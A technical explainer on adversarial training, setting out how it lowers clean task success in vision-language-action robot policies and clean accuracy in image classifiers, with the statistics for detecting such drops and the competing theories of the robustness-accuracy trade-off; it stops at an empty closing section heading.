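# Clean task success lost when robot policies are adversarially trained

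## What adversarial training changes in a robot policy, and how the loss is measured

Adversarial training trains a neural network to keep working when its inputs are disturbed. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the small disturbance that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the disturbed example. Computer vision researchers developed the method for image classifiers, where it usually reduces accuracy on undisturbed images. Roboticists apply it to policies, the learned functions that turn a robot's observations into actions. An adversarially trained policy can fail at tasks even when nothing is disturbing the robot. For example, a robot arm might miss a grasp that it used to make.

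### How robots acquire policies

In imitation learning, people record demonstrations of a task, and a network learns to predict the demonstrated action from what the robot observed at that moment. In reinforcement learning, the robot, usually simulated, tries actions instead of copying demonstrations, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total numerical reward the robot receives.

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are large policies trained by imitation. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations to map camera images and a written instruction to arm movements. OpenVLA, which has about seven billion parameters, outputs actions as discrete tokens, much like the words a language model produces. π0 generates short sequences of continuous movements.

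An adversary's options depend on how the policy is trained. In a simulator, the adversary can disturb the robot during a run and measure how far the total reward falls. VLA training normally offers only a fixed set of recordings, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RobustVLA*, so the adversary can only raise the prediction error on recorded moments. Prediction error is then a proxy for task failure, and the proxy needs checking. Guo and colleagues checked it for π0 in a pilot study and found a correlation of −0.95 between training loss and success rate.

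### The standard and the min-max objective

Let $f_\theta$ be the policy with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ a recorded observation, $y_i$ the demonstrated action and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that grows as the prediction departs from the demonstration. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization, looks for the weights with the smallest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i).$$

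Adversarial training puts a maximization inside the sum. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, give the form that most robot papers use:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\mu_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i + \mu_i),\, y_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Under the usual $\ell_\infty$ norm, the budget caps the change to each pixel. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3%, which people hardly notice. The target $y_i$ stays the same, on the assumption that such a small change does not alter the correct action.

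The perturbation budget always includes zero perturbation, so the inner maximum is at least as large as the clean loss. Adversarial training therefore minimizes an upper bound on the clean loss, and the weights with the lowest bound may fit the undisturbed data less well than the weights that standard training would find.

In reinforcement learning, the same idea becomes $\max_\pi \min_\delta \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big]$, where the policy $\pi$ maximizes its discounted reward and an adversary $\delta$ minimizes it within its own budget.

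Many methods also keep a term for the clean data and minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much clean performance the designer will risk for robustness. Guo and colleagues use this form, with a weight of 1 on each of two robust terms. Results from the mixed objective and the pure min-max objective are not directly comparable, because the mixed objective includes a term that helps protect clean performance.

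### One training step

The inner maximum can't be solved exactly for a network of realistic size, so adversarial training usually approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, PGD increases the loss when used as an attack. A training step on camera images works as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of images, instructions and demonstrated actions, and sets the perturbation $\mu_0$ to zero or to a small random value.
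2. With the weights held fixed, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. It moves each pixel a fixed distance $\alpha$ in that direction and cuts the result back to the budget: $\mu_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\mu_k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\mu_k), y)\big)$.
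4. It repeats the move $K$ times, then computes the loss on the perturbed images and updates the weights to lower that loss.

The weights have changed slightly by the next batch, so the search starts again. This repetition distinguishes adversarial training from collecting a set of hard images once and adding them to the data.

For images, Guo and colleagues use three PGD moves of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. If the search starts at the unmodified image, these moves can change a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget allows. A published $\varepsilon$ therefore gives only an upper limit on the perturbations used in training. Lechner and colleagues considered PGD too computationally demanding for training and used a close relative, the iterative fast gradient sign method, which takes $k$ moves of size $\varepsilon/k$ and so never exceeds the budget. Guo and colleagues' experiments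 show that training with a few PGD moves is feasible even for a VLA model.

In addition to pixels, Guo and colleagues perturb the demonstrated actions, with a budget of 0.03. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, optimize a patch of 50 by 50 pixels on an image of 224 by 224. The patch can contain any colours, but its area is limited to about 5% of the image. They then train the visual encoder, the part of the policy that turns images into internal features, to produce the same features with and without the patch.

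### Random augmentation is a different treatment

Random augmentation also trains on disturbed inputs, but it chooses the disturbances at random, which replaces the inner maximum with an average. The two differ greatly in high dimensions. Suppose the loss is roughly linear within the budget, with gradient $g$. The worst perturbation raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, while a random pattern of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ typically changes it by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. If all entries of $g$ are of similar size, the first is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the second for $d$ inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the worst case is about 390 times stronger than a typical random draw.

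Trained policies show the same gap between the effects of random noise and adversarial perturbations. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA that completes 96.5% of tasks on clean images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, reduced its success rate to 89.0%. Ten PGD steps within 8/255, or about 0.03 on the same scale, reduced it to 18.2%.

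Papers on "robust training" often blur the line between adversarial training and random augmentation. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) study defences against spotlight attacks. They start from a min-max objective over brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness, but find the inner search impractical and replace it with uniform random draws from wide ranges. They still call the method adversarial training. By the definitions used here it is random augmentation, so any drop in clean success it causes is weak evidence of how large the drop would be with a worst-case search.

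Other designs fall in between. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that pastes pre-optimized patches onto training images. The patches are adversarial to the original policy but are not updated as its weights change. Xu and colleagues instead keep updating their patch against the current encoder. Guo and colleagues combine PGD with a selection rule that favours whichever type of disturbance, such as rotation or dead pixels, has lately raised the loss most. They also trained a control on randomly chosen disturbances, which reached 94.8% clean success, against 95.5% for the full method and 96.0% for standard training. In that experiment, random disturbances lowered clean success at least as much as the adversarial search did, so a drop after "robust training" need not come from the adversary.

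### Three costs and the benchmark behind most of the numbers

The most visible loss is in clean success, the rate at which a policy completes its task when nothing is perturbed. The clean-success drop is this rate after standard training minus the rate after robust training, in percentage points. If the rate is 96% after standard training and 94% after robust training, the drop is 2 points, and the failure rate has risen by half, from 4% to 6%.

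Adversarial training may also require more data. This can be measured as the number of additional demonstrations, or simulator steps in reinforcement learning, that the robust policy needs to match the clean success of a standard one. The measurement requires several training runs with different amounts of data, which few studies provide.

The remaining loss is in generalization, meaning lower success on objects and instructions that were absent from training. Success on the trained tasks can stay level while this happens. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that the sample size for a claim about unseen objects is the number of objects, not the number of attempts, so five hundred attempts on five new mugs give a sample size of five.

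Most clean-success figures for VLA models come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Its four common suites contain ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot must pick up a black bowl whose position relative to other objects varies. In the Object suite, it must put different items in a basket. The Goal suite varies what the robot must achieve, and the Long suite has longer tasks. The simulator checks whether each attempt has succeeded.

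*Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official data for LIBERO's Spatial suite contain 50 demonstrations per task and that each task has a fixed set of initial states. The usual protocol runs 50 episodes per task, or 500 per suite and 2,000 across all four suites. Policies are normally tested on the same tasks they were trained on, so standard LIBERO scores measure clean success and hardly measure generalization.

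### What a test can detect

A policy that truly succeeds with probability $p$ will show a success rate that scatters around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/n$ over $n$ independent episodes. The variances of the two policies add, so the 95% interval on a clean-success drop is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n} + \frac{p_r(1-p_r)}{n}},$$

where $s$ stands for standard and $r$ for robust training.

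| Episodes per model | Success rate | 95% interval on the difference | Where such a count occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 90% | ±26 points (rough at this size) | one task on a real robot |
| 100 | about 90% | ±8.3 points | ten real tasks, ten trials each |
| 500 | about 80% | ±5.0 points | one LIBERO suite, weaker model |
| 500 | about 95% | ±2.7 points | one LIBERO suite, strong model |
| 2,000 | about 96% | ±1.2 points | four LIBERO suites |

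Guo and colleagues' half-point gap in clean success between standard and adversarial training is well within the margin of error of ±1.2 points, even if each figure is based on 2,000 episodes. A drop of more than about 1.7 points is therefore unlikely, but a drop of one point remains quite possible, so the results don't establish their conclusion that robustness left clean performance intact. The 1.2-point gap for their random control is borderline, just inside its own margin of ±1.3 points.

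Larger losses are detectable at ordinary sample sizes. Watanabe and colleagues ran 500 episodes per suite with SmolVLA, a small VLA model, before and after random augmentation that included strong colour changes. On the Long suite, clean success fell from 58.4% to 50.2%, and this 8.2-point drop is larger than the interval of about ±6.2 points. On the Spatial suite, it fell from 81.2% to 79.4%, which is well within the noise.

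Detecting a small drop in success rate takes many trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, using a test at the 5% significance level that detects a real difference 80% of the time. The same calculation for a drop from 96% to 95% gives roughly 6,700 trials per policy.

All these figures assume independent episodes, but LIBERO episodes are not fully independent because they share ten tasks and a limited set of starting scenes. The intervals also treat the two trained networks as fixed. Training again with another random seed would change both success rates, and measuring by how much requires repeated training runs, not more episodes on the same two networks. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection on robots, computes its simulation intervals across five training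 seeds for each method.

Pairing the trials, so that both policies start from the same initial states, can make a test more sensitive without more episodes. The analysis uses only the states on which their outcomes differ, so states where both succeed or both fail add no noise. If one policy alone succeeds on $b$ of $n$ states and the other alone on $c$, the estimated difference is $(b-c)/n$, with standard error $\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}\,/\,n$.

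Trinh and colleagues used 700 such pairs to compare a VLA model with and without its written reasoning, under camera noise. The outcomes differed on 52 pairs, 31 in one direction and 21 in the other. The difference was therefore 1.4 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +3.5. Treating the same episodes as unpaired would have widened the interval from about ±2.0 to about ±2.8.

Pairing helps only if the two policies tend to fail on the same scenes. In Trinh and colleagues' data they did, since fewer pairs split than the roughly 100 of 700 expected from unrelated failures at those success rates. Lin and colleagues tested four separately developed policies on identical clean scenes and obtained 3,600 pairs, of which 2,588 were joint successes, 923 split and 89 were joint failures. With an average success rate near 85%, unrelated failures would split about 930 pairs, so pairing would have gained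 almost nothing. Pairing is more likely to help with a policy and its adversarially fine-tuned copy, because the two are closely related, but a study has to report the split outcomes for readers to check this.

### Why ten trials on a real robot settle little

Tests on physical robots are slow and often use only ten trials per task. The Wilson interval works better for such small samples, since it remains reliable near 0% and 100%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates it for ten trials. Nine successes are compatible with a true success rate of 60% to 98%, and ten with a rate of 72% to 100%, so a policy with a perfect score may still fail one attempt in four. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes for any claim about a single task.

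Doubling the number of runs to twenty per policy still does not make the comparison reliable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* discusses an example in which one policy led by eighteen points over twenty runs each, yet there was a better than one-in-ten chance that the other policy was actually better. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating policies, includes a model report on two policies with twenty runs each. The evaluator did not know which policy was running and used an image overlay to reproduce the object positions. The guide still presents the report as useful where the runs cannot show which policy is more successful.

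Changes in the laboratory can also affect the measured success rate. *Mulligan* cites a case in which a policy went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8, from identical initial conditions, after an unrelated change to the room. Testing the standard and robust policies on different days can therefore produce a drop unrelated to training. *Mulligan* alternates the policies within one session for this reason.

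Real-robot trials can still establish a large loss. Watanabe and colleagues ran 80 trials per model on a task that required telling a red ball from a blue one. The undefended model succeeded in 78.8% of its trials, while models trained with careless colour augmentation succeeded in at most 48.8%. The 30-point gap is about twice the interval of ±14 points.

### Ceilings, floors and unequal training

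More episodes do not help when the test is too easy. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released robot models on the four LIBERO suites, 6,000 episodes each, and found average clean success between 96.52% and 98.10%, a range of 1.58 points. The same models' scores ranged over 14.62 points on LIBERO-Plus, which changes cameras, lighting, layout and the robot's appearance or embodiment, and over 31.08 points on LIBERO-Para, which rewords the instructions. Wang and colleagues consider only three of their six evaluations faithful enough to the official protocol for strict comparison, but those three show the same pattern, with ranges of 1.36 points on clean tasks and 14.62 on LIBERO-Plus.

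An error lowers the success rate only when it is large enough to make the task fail. If the bowl may land anywhere on the plate, a policy can become noticeably less precise without its score falling. A small drop in clean success on a saturated benchmark is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training did no damage. Guo and colleagues' real-robot tests are an extreme example. Without perturbation, every method scored 100% after 25 demonstrations per task, and again after 50 and 100 on the one task with more data. Because every clean score was at the maximum, the tests can't show a drop in clean success or whether the robust policy needed more demonstrations to reach 100%.

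A baseline that barely works distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. Trinh and colleagues ran the public OpenVLA model on pick_coke_can, a task in the simulator SimplerEnv, where it succeeded in only 10% of clean attempts. A single-step attack raised success by 28 points, and PGD raised it by 33. They attribute the gains to the attacks disrupting a systematic mistake, and they excluded the task from their comparisons. Adversarial training could have the same effect, since any change to a policy that keeps repeating one mistake may improve it. The measured drop in clean success would then be negative for reasons unrelated to robustness.

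The baseline does not have to be that poor. In Lin and colleagues' recordings, OpenVLA succeeded in 76.2% of Spatial episodes with clean images and 83.7% with mildly corrupted ones. With 600 episodes per condition, that rise is well beyond sampling error. Xu and colleagues measured about 86% for OpenVLA with clean images on the same suite, which suggests that something in Lin and colleagues' set-up lowered the model's success rate. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by reproducing the published clean scores before running any attacks.

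Unequal training is harder to spot in a results table. Many studies fine-tune a released model adversarially and compare the result with the original, which has had less training. Xu and colleagues made this kind of comparison. Their adversarially tuned encoder lowered the clean failure rate from 26.9% to 22.8% on the Goal suite but raised it on the other three suites. More practice is not an obvious explanation for the improvement on Goal, because the extra steps trained the encoder to match the original features, not to perform the task. But without a control tuned for the same number of steps on clean images, the effect of the adversary cannot be separated from the effect of further tuning.

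Guo and colleagues report training with the same batch size and number of steps (30,000) as the original π0 recipe. Even with equal steps, chance and tuning choices can affect clean success. When they varied the settings of their selection rule, clean success ranged from 93.8% to 96.2%. That 2.4-point spread is nearly five times the half-point drop they report for the main configuration.

Wu and colleagues come closest to an even comparison between image augmentation and adversarial fine-tuning. Both methods start from the same checkpoint and use the same number of training frames and optimization steps, with three training seeds each. But the clean-success figures come from only 30 episodes, so at a success rate of 90%, any difference between the two methods has a margin of error of about ±15 points.

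## Why robust image classifiers lose clean accuracy

An image classifier gives one label per image, so any harm from adversarial training directly lowers its accuracy. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 and test on the other 10,000. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after an attack alters them.

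In a typical early result, from *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval on that 7.9-point drop is about ±0.8 points, so chance cannot explain the drop, but researchers disagree about its cause.

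### Current accuracies

Robust classifiers have improved a great deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with standard ones. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four strong attacks. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the figures below are the best on RobustBench but may not be the best overall.

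| Benchmark and budget | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best standard model | Mean drop against a standard model of the same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column comes closest to measuring the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, but it probably understates the loss. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the standard accuracies from each architecture's original training recipe, although better recipes now exist. On CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the robust models were trained with extra data.

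Small networks do much worse than large ones. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two methods, from 2020 and 2023, that reach 81% to 82% clean accuracy and 49% to 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, a small network. The leaderboard's top model scores more than 11 points higher on both measures, though it differs in training method as well as size.

Clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a mid-sized network trained with a single-step attack had a clean accuracy of 89.0% at a budget of 2/255, 85.7% at 4/255, 79.8% at 8/255 and 71.1% at 12/255. A simpler single-step method had 84.9% clean accuracy at 8/255, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% because the network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training. A small drop in clean accuracy can therefore mean that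 adversarial training has failed, and the same caution applies to robot policies tested only against weak attacks.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the loss can be a property of the data, whatever the training method. Their example has two equally likely labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and $d+1$ input features:

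$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

Suppose $p=0.95$, so that the strong feature $x_1$ matches the label 95% of the time. The other features are weak, because each is only slightly correlated with the label. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time.

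Averaging the weak features cancels most of their noise. Their mean, multiplied by $y$, follows $\mathcal{N}(\eta, 1/d)$, with mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.01 here. The sign of the weak features' mean therefore matches $y$ with probability $\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d})=\Phi(3)$, or about 99.9%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A network trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

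An adversary that can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can subtract $2\eta y$ from every weak feature. This moves their mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, the mean they would have under the opposite label, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The adversary cannot change the sign of $x_1$, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that uses $x_1$ alone therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is about five points lower than the averaging classifier's. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier finds this solution.

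No other classifier can avoid the conflict. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

To see why, let $u$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and $v$ its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its overall clean error is $pu+(1-p)v$, which is at most $\delta$. After the attack, an input with label $y$ and a correct $x_1$ looks exactly like a clean input with label $-y$ and an incorrect $x_1$. On such inputs the classifier answers $y$ at rate $v$, because there $y$ is the wrong answer. By the same reasoning, it answers $y$ at rate $u$ on attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore $pv+(1-p)u$, and since $p\ge\tfrac12$,

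$$pv+(1-p)u \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)v+pu\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy ($\delta=0.01$) has at most 19% robust accuracy. This ceiling rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. The classifier based on $x_1$ attains the 95% ceiling.

People recognise photographs accurately and do not notice a change of 8/255, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, only the last few points of clean accuracy depend on features that an attacker can reverse.

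### Errors near the decision boundary, and the TRADES loss

A classifier can fail under attack for one of two reasons. Either it mislabels the clean image, or it labels the clean image correctly but a decision boundary lies so close that an allowed perturbation can cross it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call these natural error and boundary error. No image counts towards both, so

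$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has a robust error of 24.7%. Natural error accounts for 6.4%, and the remaining 18.3% is boundary error. The corresponding ImageNet model has 21.2% natural error and 16.7% boundary error. These boundary errors are lower bounds because AutoAttack may miss some successful perturbations.

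Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the two errors conflict. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates every $\varepsilon$. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong on half the inputs, and no attack can change its answer, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

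Their training method, TRADES, minimizes an upper bound on the two errors together. Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so they replace each count with a smooth loss $\phi$. For two classes, let the sign of $f(x)$ be the predicted label. The loss for natural error is $\phi(f(x)y)$. A boundary lies within the budget if some allowed $x'$ has $f(x)f(x')\le 0$. Provided that $\phi$ is at least 1 for zero and negative arguments,

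$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big) \quad\text{for any } \lambda>0 .$$

Adding the two losses and extending them to several classes gives the form that researchers use in practice, with $\beta=1/\lambda$:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))\Big].$$

The robust term in TRADES compares the prediction on the perturbed image with the prediction on the clean image, whereas the standard min-max objective compares it with the correct label. The TRADES term therefore also works on unlabeled images. The search for a perturbation has to start from a small random offset, because the two predictions are identical at the clean image and the gradient there is zero.

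A larger $\beta$ favours robustness over clean accuracy. In the 2019 experiments with a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising $\beta$ further to 5 increased robust accuracy to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy to 81.7%, which is about a third of the earlier robustness gain for a slightly larger loss of clean accuracy. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range of $\beta$.

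Adding unperturbed images to ordinary adversarial training has a similar effect. At a budget of 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues measured 79.6% clean and 41.9% robust accuracy when all training images were adversarial. When half were clean, clean accuracy rose to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell to 37.6%.

The split into natural and boundary error holds for every classifier, so it cannot show that reducing one must increase the other. Varying $\beta$ also does not trace out the best possible combinations of the two. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compared TRADES with a different smooth loss on the same large network. On CIFAR-100, the new loss gave 2.54 points more clean accuracy and 1.12 points more robust accuracy than TRADES did.

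### Too little data to learn a robust function

In the 2019 experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues, both networks labelled every training image correctly. The adversarially trained one did so even under attack, so it had enough capacity to fit the perturbed images. The 7.9-point loss in clean accuracy appeared only on new images, which suggests that the network failed to generalize from limited data.

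They show how this can happen even when one function is both accurate and robust. The function in their example is a staircase, flat around each whole number and one unit higher at the next. Almost all the data lie exactly on whole numbers, where the staircase coincides with a straight line. Given a few examples, standard training fits the line and predicts well. Robust training requires the same output slightly to either side of each example, so the fitted curve needs a flat step at each one. It predicts poorly at whole numbers missing from the training data. Once the data include all the whole numbers, the robust fit becomes accurate and eventually predicts better than the line. The training problem is convex, so failed optimization is not the cause.

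A later paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), shows the same effect in a regression with three weights. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, \theta_3)$ and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest, $(0,0,\theta_3)$. Adding a correctly labelled example at $(1,1,0)$, standing in for a perturbed copy, forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest solution becomes $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\theta_3)$.

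The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to ½, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to ½. If test inputs have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second, the expected squared error rises from 1 to $(1+10)/4=2.75$. Correct information has made the predictions worse because the preference for small weights changed both weights when only the first was wrong. One more example that separates the two weights would remove the error.

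When data is very scarce, adversarial training can lower even robust accuracy. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), classifiers trained on 20 or 50 images became less robust to blur or lighting attacks as the perturbations allowed in training grew larger. With enough images, adversarial training improved robustness.

More data also reduces the loss of clean accuracy on real photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training was smaller with larger subsets. They then tested robust self-training, in which a standard network labels extra images and a new network trains adversarially on both the original and extra images. With 500,000 extra images, clean accuracy after adversarial training rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%.

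But the extra images also improved standard training, which reached 96.4% accuracy. When both methods used the same half a million additional images, ten times the original training set, the drop in clean accuracy shrank by about two fifths, from 7.9 points to 4.6.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could help clean accuracy when data were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found no drop on MNIST and attributed the disagreement to their different initialization, which made training more successful.

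The two trends may also be parts of a single curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues that, for small perturbations, the gap first grows with the amount of data, then shrinks and finally disappears. Experiments that cover different parts of this curve would show opposite trends. For larger perturbations, which can change the correct answer, Min and colleagues prove that the gap never closes.

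### Are the classes too close together?

If a small perturbation could turn a typical cat image into a typical dog image, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether classes are this close by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary can perturb both images towards each other, so a classifier can be accurate and robust on both only if the distance is more than twice the perturbation budget.

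| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

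The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. Restricted ImageNet has an unusually small perturbation budget, but its classes would also be more than twice the budget apart at the 4/255 now common for ImageNet, since twice that is only 0.031.

Yang and colleagues then prove that if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than $r$. For each class $i$, define the score $f_i(x)=\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{class } i)/r$, and choose the class with the lowest score. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label stays correct. The scores are also smooth, changing by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods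 and is not inherent in these image tasks.

The separation measurements do not support such a strong conclusion, because the proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible image of each class, while the measurements cover a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution, but they expect close pairs of images from different classes to be rare.

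The example of Tsipras and colleagues shows that the trade-off can exist even when a sample contains no close pairs with different labels. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs with different labels will almost always differ greatly in at least one feature. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest such pair would be about 4 units apart, against a perturbation budget of 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test, yet no classifier can have both 99% accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy on new inputs. Yang and colleagues are right that the full distribution violates their separation condition, because its normally distributed features are unbounded, but a test based on distances between sampled images could not detect this.

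Their training experiments provide better evidence. On CIFAR-10, a standard network scored 6 points lower on test images than on training images, while an adversarially trained one scored 16 points lower. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and often improves generalization, reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 10.3 to 8.7 points. On SVHN, dropout reduced the loss from 3.5 to 1.5 points for a version of robust self-training that used no extra images. Better generalization recovered some of the lost accuracy, but most of the CIFAR-10 loss remained.

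### Predictions for more data and larger models

The explanations have different practical consequences.

| Explanation | With more training data | With a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can reverse useful features (Tsipras and colleagues) | The drop remains | The drop remains, because the bound applies to every classifier |
| Natural and boundary error (Zhang and colleagues) | No prediction | No prediction |
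| Limited data (Raghunathan and colleagues) | The drop eventually shrinks, possibly to zero | No reliable benefit, since a larger model can leave more of the function undetermined |
| Separated classes but poor generalization (Yang and colleagues) | The drop shrinks if generalization improves | The drop may shrink if the model can learn a smoother function |

The self-training results suggest that limited data explains a substantial part of the drop. Where Bunzel could match architectures exactly, the mean drop was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the limited-data explanation, because CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class. Telling 100 classes apart is also harder, so the amount of data per class may not be the only cause.

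The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time, which suggests that at least some of it is avoidable. In 2019, robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25 points below the best standard model of the time. In 2024, they averaged 77.4%, about 14 points below the best standard model of that year. The images had not changed, so much of the earlier gap came from the architectures and training methods. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to remove, but none of these experiments measures how much.

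The evidence on model size is less clear. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes three robust XCiT models for ImageNet, with 26, 46 and 104 million parameters. From the smallest to the largest, robust accuracy rose from 43.1% to 49.6% and clean accuracy from 74.5% to 75.8%. The test used 1,000 images, too few to establish a 1.3-point gain in clean accuracy without an image-by-image comparison. Standard models also improve with size, so a larger robust model with higher clean accuracy does not necessarily lose less accuracy relative to a standard model. The law of robustness, a theorem, gives one reason to expect larger models to help, and scaling studies such as *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) address the question directly.

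### From image labels to robot actions

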